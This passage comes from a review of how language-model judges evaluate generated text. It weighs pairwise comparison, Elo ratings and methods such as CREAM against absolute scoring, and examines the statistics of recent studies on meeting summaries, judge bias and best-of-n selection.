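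*LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) applies similar reasoning to language models, using them to compare responses on one attribute at a time, such as coherence. It evaluates only the resulting ranks because "scores often only have relative meaning".

### Ties and top marks

Language models that score on a fine scale often use only a few of the available values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Many answers to the same question therefore received the same score, which gave no way to choose between them.

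Landesberg then compared two ways of picking the better answer in 7,000 pairs. GPT-5's separate scores for the two answers tied on 59.8% of the pairs. When GPT-5 was given both answers and could choose one or declare a tie, it declared a tie on only 3.9%. Direct comparison evidently detected differences that the scores missed. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, direct comparison chose that answer 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the labels were close to 94.1% where they were far apart.

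However, comparison did worse than scoring when the judge had to pick the best of four answers by comparing every pair under a strict budget. This happened with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. Tied scores also matter less for ranking systems than for choosing one answer. If System P scores higher than Q on one source in ten and ties on the rest, P still has the higher average.

Not all judges bunch their scores. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two of OpenAI's open-weight models used most of the scale, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored nearly everything close to 10. An evaluator whose judge bunches its scores could try a different judge before giving up on scores.

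A judge comparing pairs can also declare many ties if it is allowed to. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared passages by their relevance to a search query and called between 24% and 45% of pairs ties, depending on the model. Ties were more common when the passages were closer in relevance. When the models did choose, they were right more than 85% of the time. GPT-5's low rate of ties may therefore be due as much to the model and the prompt as to pairwise comparison.

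### How far judges agree about systems

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, makes the strongest recent case for comparison. It concerns a problem that more data cannot solve. Suppose one judge likes the style of System P and another likes the style of System Q. Scoring more outputs reduces the effect of chance, but each judge will go on favouring the same system. A ranking from a single judge therefore has a maximum reliability:

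σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

Here σ_s² is the variance between systems, and σ_sj² is the variance from judges favouring different systems. A value of 1 would mean all judges agreed about the systems once they had seen enough outputs.

Nine judge models scored about 40 systems' answers to questions from four sets on a scale from 0 to 5. The maximum reliability of a single judge ranged from 0.600 to 0.792. In a smaller experiment, four judges compared each of 11 systems with GPT-4o mini, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The variance was 0.0801 between systems and 0.0011 from judges' differing preferences. Dividing the first figure by the sum of the two gives a maximum reliability of 0.986.

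The advantage is smaller with a better panel. Anand deliberately included a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate, and treats the other six, all current models, as the main panel. With those six, the maximum for scores rises to between 0.798 and 0.929. Anand's claim that even the low end of the uncertainty range for comparisons is above every maximum for scores is true only of the lower set of figures. Without the oldest systems, the range for comparisons begins at 0.824, which is below three of the four values for the current panel. Comparison is probably still better, but 11 systems are too few to say by how much.

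The same experiment gives only limited support to the claim that comparison reveals small differences. With one judge and 30 questions, two systems' win rates had to differ by about 19 percentage points to be distinguishable from noise, and with 500 questions, by about 10 points. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons that Anand collected was 7 points. A system also won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first, so an evaluator who uses only one order could mistake position for quality. Judges that agree closely can still be wrong, since they may share a preference that people don't.

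### How CREAM ranks meeting summaries

Meeting summaries are well suited to pairwise comparison because transcripts are long and companies rarely have a gold reference for each one. *CREAM* (Gong, Ai and colleagues, 2024) proposed an evaluation method that uses neither a gold reference nor the transcript. A shorter version appeared at Interspeech 2025 as *Comparison-Based Automatic Evaluation for Meeting Summarization*.

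They began by testing absolute scoring on QMSum, a public collection of 232 meetings with an average of 557 speaking turns each. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote the summaries. A judge then listed the key facts in the transcript and checked how many of them each summary contained. For comparison, GPT-4o did the same with key facts from human-written summaries. These are the completeness scores with at most 16 facts per list:

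| Summariser | Facts from human summary, GPT-4o as judge | Facts from transcript, GPT-4o as judge | Facts from transcript, GPT-4 as judge | Facts from transcript, GPT-3.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2% | 89.7% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4 | 57.9% | 88.5% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.9% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, every summariser scored at least 99%, although the summaries contained only 56% to 78% of the facts in the human-written ones. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of extracting facts from long conversations and to a bias towards machine-written summaries. GPT-4's short lists of facts may also be part of the reason. For one meeting, it listed about 13 facts whether the limit was 16 or 100. A list that short may contain only the main points, which almost any summary would include.

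CREAM stands for "Comparison-Based Reference-Free Elo-Ranked Automatic Evaluation for Meeting Summarization". It takes two summaries of the same meeting and proceeds as follows:

1. It joins the two summaries into one text.
2. GPT-4o lists the key facts in this text, up to a limit of 16 or 30. Each fact is a short statement that mentions at most two or three people or things.
3. GPT-4o takes each summary in turn and decides, for every fact on the list, whether the summary supports it. If so, it gives the numbers of the relevant sentences.
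4. The program calculates two scores for each summary. Completeness is the number of supported facts divided by the number of facts on the list. Conciseness is the number of sentences that support at least one listed fact divided by the number of sentences in the summary.
5. The results become wins, losses and draws, which update an Elo rating for each system. Completeness and conciseness have separate rankings.

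GPT-4o checks each summary separately against the same list of facts and never picks the better one directly. The comparison comes from using the same list for both. CREAM is therefore partly a form of absolute scoring, with a new checklist for every pair. Unlike a bare verdict, the checklist lets a person see which facts are missing from each summary. Leaving out the transcript also makes the process cheaper and avoids sending confidential meetings to the judge.

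### What the result rests on

Gong and colleagues report that CREAM raised the rank correlation with the gold order from 0.5 to 1.0 for both completeness and conciseness. They ranked only three systems, so this improvement means correcting the order of just two neighbours, and a random order would match the gold order perfectly one time in six.

The neighbours, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were nearly tied, with gold scores of 56.2% and 57.9%. GPT-4o's absolute scores reversed their order, at 89.7% and 88.5%, but correctly placed GPT-4o far ahead of both. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which accounts for the size of the gaps, is 0.98. Three points are too few for that figure to mean much either, but it shows that little was wrong with the original scores.

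With GPT-4o as the judge, absolute scores for conciseness already ranked the systems in the gold order, so pairwise comparison could not improve the ranking. The scores, based on transcript facts, were 96.0% for GPT-4, 91.9% for GPT-3.5 and 70.5% for GPT-4o.

The gold order is not fully independent of CREAM. No person ranked the summaries, although Gong and colleagues call the order a human ranking. People wrote the reference summaries, and GPT-4o scored each system against the facts in them. GPT-4o also judged the summaries for CREAM and wrote one of the three sets of summaries. Some of the agreement between CREAM and the gold order may come from using the same judge twice, and a judge may also favour its own writing.

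There is a further problem with the completeness ranking. The paper prints each system's average score against each opponent in a grid, and its text says that a cell gives the score of the system named in the column. The scores make more sense if they belong to the system named in the row. Neither reading gives the published order, as these figures for lists of up to 16 facts show:

| Pair | If cells belong to the row | If cells belong to the column |
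|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 | 78.8% to 76.6% | 76.6% to 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5 against GPT-4o | 84.2% to 92.1% | 92.1% to 84.2% |
| GPT-4 against GPT-4o | 86.6% to 94.0% | 94.0% to 86.6% |
| Resulting order | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o |
| Correlation with the published order (GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The row reading is almost certainly right. It gives the published order for conciseness, while the column reading gives the reverse. The row reading also fits a second experiment on the company's own Zoom meetings, where it ranks short summaries as more concise than long ones. On completeness, however, it gives the same order as the absolute scores that CREAM was supposed to improve on. Lists of up to 30 facts give the same result.

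The published ranking could still be correct. Elo counts wins regardless of margin, so GPT-4 could have a lower average but a higher rating if it beat GPT-3.5 narrowly on most meetings and lost badly on a few. The number of wins on individual meetings would settle the question, but neither version of the paper gives those numbers, the K-factor, or the final ratings.

The final table, which is for lists of up to 16 facts, mistakenly gives GPT-3.5 a gold completeness score of 54.8%, which comes from the run with up to 30 facts. The correct score is 56.2%, so the gap between second and third place should be 1.7 points instead of 3.1. The order doesn't change, but with a gap that small, it might change with a different set of meetings.

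### Invented facts count as coverage

CREAM does not use the transcript, so it treats every claim in either summary as a fact about the meeting. Suppose two summaries each contain eight true claims, six of which appear in both. Summary A also contains two false claims, such as a deadline nobody set and a budget nobody approved. The joint list then has ten true claims and two false ones.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
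|---|---|---|
| True facts included | 8 | 8 |
| False facts included | 2 | 0 |
| Completeness under CREAM | 10/12, or 83% | 8/12, or 67% |
| Completeness counting only true facts | 8/10, or 80% | 8/10, or 80% |

The summaries tie on the true facts, but A wins because of its invented ones. The conciseness score doesn't correct this. If each fact has its own sentence, every sentence in A supports something on the list, so both summaries score 100%. A system that matched its competitor on the true facts and added invented ones for every meeting would win every comparison.

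The opposite error can occur when both summaries leave out the main decision of the meeting, because the decision then can't appear on the list and neither summary is penalized for the omission. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a summary covers the small talk but misses the decisions, and CREAM may still rate it as the more complete of the two. They suggest filtering the list for importance but did not test this.

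CREAM leaves out factual accuracy because GPT-4o judged it poorly. When GPT-4o looked for factual errors in summaries of the company's own meetings, its results had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.14 with human judgments of individual summaries. Many of the errors it reported were false alarms, and most of the real ones came from mistakes in the automatic transcripts. Human reviewers rarely found that a summariser had made something up. These results justify not relying on GPT-4o's error reports, but they don't make CREAM safe for comparing systems that invent facts at different rates. A developer who used CREAM to choose between prompts could pick the one that produces the most invented details.

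A less obvious weakness of the conciseness score is that it depends heavily on how many facts the evaluator allows on the list. The facts come from a text that includes every sentence of both summaries. With no limit, almost any sentence that says something definite would match a fact, and nearly every summary would score as perfectly concise. With a limit of 16, some facts don't fit, and the sentences that contain them count as padding. GPT-4o's conciseness against GPT-3.5 was 67.3% with up to 16 facts and 89.7% with up to 30, on the same summaries.

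In *Beyond Transcripts*, Chaparala, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) later used the fact list without Elo to test whether people write better summaries of telephone conversations from the audio or from a transcript. For each of 13 conversations, they joined all the summaries into one text, had a model list up to 30 facts from it, and scored each summary by the share of those facts it supported. Because every summary of a conversation was scored against the same list, they could compare the scores directly without ratings. The scores are still relative, since adding another summary could change the list and all the scores.

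First drafts written from audio scored 0.19, against 0.38 for those written from transcripts, but they were only half as long. When Chaparala and colleagues divided each score by the number of words, the difference was no longer significant. Length doesn't explain every difference in score, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.64 and a small Llama model scored 0.30 with summaries of almost equal length. The researchers also had GPT-4o separately rate consistency with the transcript, which is the main thing the fact list leaves out.

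### A panel of judges with access to the source

Braun and Forell (2025), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, designed a more conventional pairwise comparison system and presented it at GEM, a workshop on evaluating generated text. Unlike CREAM, it shows the judges the source and asks them directly which output is better.

Five models act as judges: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B. Each evaluates every pair twice, once in each order, to offset position bias. The prompt includes a worked example from an earlier comparison and requires reasons before the verdict. For n outputs and m judges, the procedure takes n(n − 1) × m calls, or 100 calls for five outputs and five judges.

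The evaluator then decides how much agreement is enough for a win. With a threshold of 75%, an output wins if at least three quarters of the verdicts favour it, and the pair counts as a draw if neither output reaches that share. Alternatively, the evaluator can use no threshold and update the ratings after every verdict. If eight of ten verdicts favour A, the two for B cancel out two of A's, and A gains from the other six. In either case, the program calculates Elo ratings for several random orderings of the results, as Boubdir and colleagues recommended.

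Braun and Forell tested this on competency profiles, which are short descriptions of a researcher's areas of expertise. Twenty researchers each supplied the abstracts of 5 to 10 of their own papers. Language models wrote several profiles from the abstracts, and the researchers ranked the profiles of themselves. This is better evidence than CREAM has, because the people who did the ranking knew the right answer and no language model had a part in it. These are the average Spearman correlations between the researchers' rankings and the Elo rankings:

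| Agreement needed for a win | All five judges | Llama 3.1 8B alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 75% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| No threshold | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Requiring near-unanimity from the panel lowered the correlation, because a single dissenting judge could turn a useful result into a draw. A simple majority worked best, but at that setting one small model did as well as all five together with a fifth of the calls. The correlations varied by about 0.2 around each average, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.85 is not meaningful, and there is no evidence that the panel justified the extra calls. The panel did do better than Llama alone when every verdict counted separately.

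The p-values for these correlations are high, from 0.10 to 0.26, which suggests that each researcher ranked only about five profiles. If these p-values are averages over separate tests, one per researcher, they understate the evidence, because 20 researchers whose rankings mostly agree with the judges' are much stronger evidence than one. The agreement is probably real, but Braun and Forell never had the same judges score the profiles one at a time, so their experiment can't show whether scoring would have done worse. They chose comparison because others had found absolute scores inconsistent.

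They also suggest treating a gap below 50 Elo points as practically a tie and one above 150 as a difference that users would notice. This guide is hard to apply because the size of the gap depends on whether thresholds are used. In their own results, the average gap between neighbouring profiles was 107 points with thresholds and 159 without, so the same profiles would count as moderately different under one setting and strongly different under the other.

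Giving every judge an equal vote assumes that they are equally reliable. *Who can we trust?* instead adds a reliability parameter for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model, and estimates these parameters and the ranking together from the comparisons alone. This could help when one judge on a panel is much better than the rest. Without human verdicts to check against, however, the method could rate judges as reliable because they share a bias with most of the panel.

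## The case for scoring each output separately

Suppose a company is choosing between five meeting summarisers, all of which regularly report decisions that nobody made. Pairwise comparison will still rank one of them first. But if the company scores each summary separately, and the best summariser averages 2 out of 5 for consistency with the transcript, it knows not to buy any of them.

A system's score also stays the same when its competitors change, whereas its Bradley–Terry rating may change. If A beats B 60–40, A leads by 70 points. Adding a third system, C, that loses 60–40 to B and splits its comparisons evenly with A cuts A's lead over B to 23 points.

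Scoring each output separately takes one call per output and rules out position bias, because the judge sees one text at a time. Anand found that this bias varied widely between systems, and that being shown first raised one system's win rate by 25 percentage points. Showing each pair in both orders corrects for this but doubles the number of calls.

The main argument for scoring each output separately is that comparison draws a judge's attention to whatever differs between two texts, even if the difference is trivial. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for an engineering job. Alice may get the job because she speaks more fluently, even if Bob has stronger technical skills. An interviewer who assesses each candidate separately against the job description is less likely to make this mistake.

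### How a change of tone affects verdicts and scores

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this argument by having a language model rewrite chatbot answers in a different style while keeping their content. They used three styles, which they call distractors:

- Assertiveness: the answer sounds confident and authoritative. For a puzzle about bus passengers, "There were 15 people" became "It is indisputable that 15 people". The correct number is 38, and the rewrite kept the error.
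- Prolixity: the answer uses long sentences and academic vocabulary.
- Sycophancy: the answer flatters the user and is excessively polite.

The judges were four models with freely downloadable weights, two small and two large. For pairwise comparison, each judge evaluated every pair in both orders and could choose a tie. For absolute scoring, it rated each answer from 1 to 7.

The first dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, has 400 prompts. Each combines a question with three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including a certain word. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three instructions and then restyled it without breaking any. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, so the right verdict on each pair was a tie.

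The second dataset was MT-Bench, which has 80 open-ended questions with answers from six chatbots of 2023. No program can check these answers, so Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers a judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini restyle the other answer and asked the judge again. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the restyled answer. The paper gives no separate rule for scores, but the same definition implies that the restyled answer must score higher than the other one.

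| Judge | Ties on equal answers, scoring | Ties on equal answers, comparing | Flips, scoring | Flips, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, restyling flipped about 35% of comparisons and 9% of scores. The three styles had almost the same effect, and the large judges were no more resistant than the small ones.

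In a further test, GPT-4 wrote answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting instructions. When the faulty answers had an ordinary tone, both comparison and scoring identified the answer that followed the instructions. When they sounded assertive, the two large judges became much less accurate at comparing, especially if the answer broke only one or two instructions, but their accuracy at scoring hardly changed. This is the best evidence in the paper for scoring, because each pair had a right answer and a tie would not have counted as correct.

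Tripathi and colleagues also tried to manipulate a leaderboard. They calculated Elo ratings for the six MT-Bench chatbots, first from comparisons and then from scores converted into wins and losses. They made the answers of the bottom three in each ranking more assertive and recalculated the ratings. The bottom three rose considerably when the ratings came from comparisons and moved less when they came from scores. But the bottom three by score included GPT-4, which was generally considered the strongest of the six, so the ranking from scores was probably wrong before any manipulation.

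### Why fewer flips may not mean better judgment

Some of the stability of scores could come from ties. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip, but it would be useless. Suppose two answers score 6 and 5, and restyling the second raises its score to 6. This tie does not count as a flip, even though the style affected the score.

It is unclear how much of the 9% this explains. Tripathi and colleagues say they calculated each score by averaging the numbers from 1 to 7, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Two different texts would almost never have exactly the same average, yet the scores tied on at least 84.6% of the equal pairs. They must have rounded the averages or used only the most likely number when counting ties, but the paper doesn't mention either. It also gives no tie rate for MT-Bench. The study had no neutral rewrite as a control, so some flips may have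 happened because o3-mini made an old chatbot's answer clearer.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) shows how a judge can appear less biased by declaring more ties. Judges compared pairs of answers in which one had citations or source labels. When the content was the same, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time on one dataset, so a much newer judge was still sensitive to presentation. Under stricter instructions to ignore citations, judges stopped choosing worse answers that had them. But some of these instructions also led judges to declare ties when the answer without citations was better because its reasoning was more complete. Two annotators had both preferred the more complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs.

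Zhao and colleagues got better results by having a model remove the citations before the judge compared the answers. The better answer then won in 96.5% to 100% of cases. An evaluator who knows which feature is distracting the judge can therefore remove it and still use pairwise comparison.

A judge that prefers one of two equally good outputs does not necessarily distort a ranking. If it picks at random, two equal systems each win about half the time, and over 200 articles the win rate will usually be within 7 points of 50%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports unstable verdicts, with an average gap of only 0.19 points out of 10 in GPT-4o mini's scores. Such verdicts are of little use for choosing between two particular answers, but they mostly cancel out over many articles.

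A judge's consistent preference for one style does not cancel out over many comparisons. If one of two equally good summarisers always writes assertively and the judge prefers its version 70% of the time, that summariser gains a 147-point Elo lead. This is a realistic risk because the same model and prompt produce all of a system's summaries, so they tend to share a style. But the effect is probably smaller than in the experiment, because two systems that both write plain minutes differ less in style than an ordinary answer and a deliberately assertive one.

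### Deceptive pairs and ordinary pairs

Jeong and colleagues tested both methods on two kinds of pairs. LLMBar-Adversarial contains 319 pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. They also took 1,131 human judgments on ordinary chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people.

| Judge | Deceptive pairs, scoring | Deceptive pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
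|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Scoring worked better on the deceptive pairs, while comparison worked better on the ordinary ones. Scoring's advantage was 16 points for the weakest judge but only 2 for GPT-4o, which suggests that better judges are harder to deceive in either format. All these judges are now old, but Zhao and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5 suggest that the problem may remain.

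The contrast between the two datasets is not entirely fair, because Jeong and colleagues scored them differently. For the deceptive pairs, they used scores averaged over the judge's probabilities, which rarely tie. For MT-Bench, they used the single score the judge wrote, which ties more often. Scoring may therefore look weaker on ordinary pairs partly because of ties that a finer score would have broken.

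They also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong comparisons. In 64, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. To fix this, they had the judge assess each answer separately in writing, then use the two assessments to compare the answers. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on deceptive pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as scoring, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67.2% to 64.1%. GPT-4o's results barely changed.

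### When one answer is known to be better

Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PERSEVALBENCH*, provide the strongest response to Tripathi and colleagues. They built 403 pairs of chatbot replies to users with a long conversation history. In each pair, one reply correctly uses what the user said earlier, and the other contains a planted error. For example, a user first insists on a fully online degree and later accepts a partly in-person one, but the faulty reply still recommends only online courses. The two replies are similar in style, completeness and factual accuracy, so the error is almost the only difference a judge can use to choose between them.

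Five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, judged the pairs by both methods. When they scored each reply from 1 to 5, the correct reply scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. When they compared the two replies directly, they chose the correct one 89.0% of the time. They made the same choice in both orders for 90.5% of pairs.

Scoring put the faulty reply ahead in only about 1% of pairs, while comparison failed to pick the correct reply in 11%. When the two scores differed, the correct reply had the higher score 98% of the time. An evaluator who wants to avoid wrongly calling one reply better might therefore prefer scoring. But comparison would work better for someone who has to pick one reply from each pair, because scoring with ties broken at random would be right only 81% of the time. Either method would have ranked the better of two systems first over many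 conversations.

Liu and colleagues caution that spotting an error is easier with a correct reply alongside it. In their main test, judges saw one reply at a time and had to decide whether it used the conversation history properly. Kimi K2.5 caught 66.5% of the errors but also rejected 24.6% of the correct replies, while Qwen3-32B caught only 32.0% of the errors and rejected 2.5% of the correct replies. On a subset of 100 conversations, two people caught an average of 76.0% of the errors and rejected an average of 5.5% of the correct replies.

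These results weaken a central argument for absolute scoring, which is that it can show when every system is bad. It can do this only if the judge can recognise a bad output without comparing it to another. A company that rejects summaries scoring below 4 out of 5 needs to check how many bad ones score 4 or more.

### Making scores finer

Many scores tie because judges tend to give high scores. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports that GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries from one system the top score for consistency. Because these scores did not vary, the researchers could not calculate their correlation with human ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in 12 newer judges. Some of them gave average scores of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to answers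 that GPT-4 had judged the worse of a pair.

A longer scale reduces ties but does not always add information. When Girrbach and colleagues changed the scale from 5 points to 10, Llama 3 70B's tie rate fell from 42.5% to 27.1%, and most of the difference became correct verdicts. InternLM2.5 20B's tie rate fell from 69.0% to 33.8%, but correct verdicts rose by 17 percentage points and wrong ones by 18, so the extra distinctions it made were no better than guesses.

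A more reliable method uses the probabilities behind the score. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and normally only the choice it makes appears in the output. The evaluator can instead average over all the possible scores:

score = the sum, over every number k on the scale, of k × p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability of the score k, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the scores add up to 1. Suppose a judge is 60% likely to give Summary P a 4 and 40% likely to give it a 5, while for Summary Q it is 60% likely to give a 4 and 40% likely to give a 3. If the judge writes the most likely score, both summaries get a 4, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.4 for P and 3.6 for Q.

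*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared these averages with the most likely judgment for four judges. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 tests, which covered comparisons as well as separate scores. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages scored the right answer higher in 72% of those ties. On a 99-point scale, the share of ties rose slightly, to 20%.

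Averaging over a judge's possible scores, instead of taking the most likely one, brought scoring close to comparison in accuracy. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, GPT-4o was right 84.0% of the time with its most likely scores, 88.0% with averaged scores and 90.5% with its best comparison method. Llama 3.1 8B was right more often with averaged scores (79.3%) than with its best comparison method (76.8%). Wang and colleagues suggest that comparison needs a stronger judge because the judge must consider more text at once.

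Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score can undo some of this benefit. After writing an explanation, the model puts most of the probability on one number, so the average adds little information beyond that number. Across the four judges on RewardBench, leaving out the explanation raised the accuracy of averaged scores by 6.5 points and of the most likely scores by 1.4. However, evaluators then have no written reason for a summary's score.

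Some companies do not reveal these probabilities, but an evaluator can still ask for several scores and average them. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, the share of prompts on which the top answers tied fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy in choosing the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of the score differences that broke ties evidently contained little information about quality.

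Better instructions can also make separate scores more reliable. Anand first had judges score answers to MT-Bench questions from 0 to 5 with a general rubric, then with the benchmark's own prompt, a ten-point scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The maximum reliability of a single judge rose from 0.623 to 0.798. Some of the gain may come from the reference answers, which evaluators of summaries usually lack.

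### Scoring against a set of graded examples

Lawrence and colleagues found a way to get an absolute score out of comparisons. For each article and criterion, a language model writes the worst and best summaries it can, then three of intermediate quality. These examples have values from 1 to 5. The judge compares the summary under evaluation with each example and says whether it is better, worse or similar. The score is

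s = the sum, for i from 1 to 5, of i × (p(better than example i) − p(worse than example i))

Suppose a summary is clearly better than examples 1 to 3, similar to example 4 and worse than example 5. Its score is 1 + 2 + 3 + 0 − 5, or 1. A summary similar to example 3 would score 1 + 2 + 0 − 4 − 5, or −6. Summaries that match the five examples in turn score −14, −11, −6, 1 and 10, so the gaps between scores widen as quality rises. The uneven gaps don't affect which of two summaries scores higher on an article, but they matter when setting a minimum score.

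With Llama 3 8B as the judge, the method's average summary-level correlation with human ratings on SummEval was 0.37, against 0.36 for a comparison method called PairS and 0.32 for G-Eval, which averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. These small differences suggest that the method is about as accurate as comparison, and its scores stay fixed when competitors change. However, a model must write five examples for every article and criterion, and Lawrence and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The judge also still compares texts, so a confident tone could raise a summary's score just as it wins ordinary comparisons.

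### Scores that correlate well but choose badly

Some developers generate several outputs for the same input and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n selection. Landesberg tested it on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. Its choices achieved 21.0% of the quality improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones.

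The overall correlation was higher because some prompts got better answers than others. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the labels and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores. In an extreme case, a judge might give every summary of a simple news item a 5 and every summary of a confusing court report a 3. If people also rate the news summaries higher, the judge's scores will correlate with theirs, even though the scores don't show which summary of an article is better.

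Landesberg says that overall correlation can be suitable for ranking whole systems. But the judge in the court report example would give every system the same average, so overall correlation may not be suitable. System-level agreement is a better test because all the systems summarise the same articles, so differences between articles cancel out.

The weak result is partly due to the judge. On a shared sample of about 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's scores had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69.4% of the possible improvement. The test set also affects the overall correlation. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the original four, GPT-5's rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at separating answers of similar quality. A developer who wants to choose between similar drafts should test the judge on such drafts.

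With two answers to choose from, GPT-5 achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement by comparing them directly and 21.1% by scoring them separately, although 500 of the 7,000 pairs were easy to judge because they included a deliberately bad answer. With four answers, scoring did better. GPT-4.1 mini achieved 26.2% of the possible improvement with scores and 12.3% with comparisons, while GPT-5 achieved 79.8% with scores and 68.6% with comparisons in a trial of only 40 prompts.

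## The case for separate criteria and a check against the source

In a case study for *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues had five recent models each write an abstract of the paper. All five abstracts read well but contained errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the paper used eight linguistic measures when it used seven, and GPT-5.4 named the wrong model as the closest to human writers. A judge without the paper could not find either error, whether by comparing the abstracts in pairs or by scoring them one at a time.

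Supporters of separate criteria and source checks think the choice between comparing and scoring texts matters less than what the judge can check and what the evaluator asks the judge.

### What a single verdict can hide

If a judge reports only that one summary is better, nobody can tell whether it won because it was accurate, complete or pleasant to read. According to *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), people more readily believe text that is easy to process, and a good overall impression raises their ratings of individual qualities (the halo effect). *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people's overall preferences captured many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. People also preferred assertive answers, much as the model judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study did.

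An overall verdict also depends on how much weight a judge gives each quality, which judges rarely state. Two people can agree that Summary A is more complete and Summary B is better written, yet choose different winners. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023), the researchers carefully compared pairs of summaries themselves, and their average agreement was only 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement. Different weights may be part of the reason, but many of the summaries were also close in quality.

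*Style Over Substance* (2023) proposed giving each system a separate Elo rating for each criterion. A buyer could then see that one summariser leads on accuracy and another on language.

### Human and model summaries, criterion by criterion

The largest recent test of this approach is the main experiment in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. Liu and colleagues compared human reference summaries with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, using five datasets:

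| Dataset | What the summaries condense | Sources rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | 300 |
| SciNews | Scientific papers, for general readers | 300 |
| DiverseSumm | Several news articles on one event | 200 |
| VISTA | Videos of scientific talks | 300 |
| EurLexSum | European Union laws, in 24 languages | 720 |

For each source, three crowd workers saw the original and all six summaries in random order. They did not know who had written which, or that a person had written one. They rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

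- Informativeness: whether it contains the key information.
- Faithfulness: whether every claim is accurate, judged by the source or, for general knowledge, by a credible outside reference.
- Coherence: whether it is well organised, grammatical and easy to read.
- Conciseness: whether it avoids repetition and padding.

The workers then ranked the six summaries by overall quality. Liu and colleagues calculated win rates from these rankings, counting a win whenever a worker ranked one summary above another. The human summaries had win rates of 66% to 90%, which correspond to leads of 115 to 382 Elo points. However, no worker chose between just two summaries. A ranking of six produces 15 pairwise results that cannot contradict each other, so they are weaker evidence than 15 separate judgments.

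The human summaries' advantage came from informativeness and faithfulness, where their ratings were 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's. They trailed GPT and Claude on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25 points. Length doesn't explain the human lead on content, because the human summaries were shorter.

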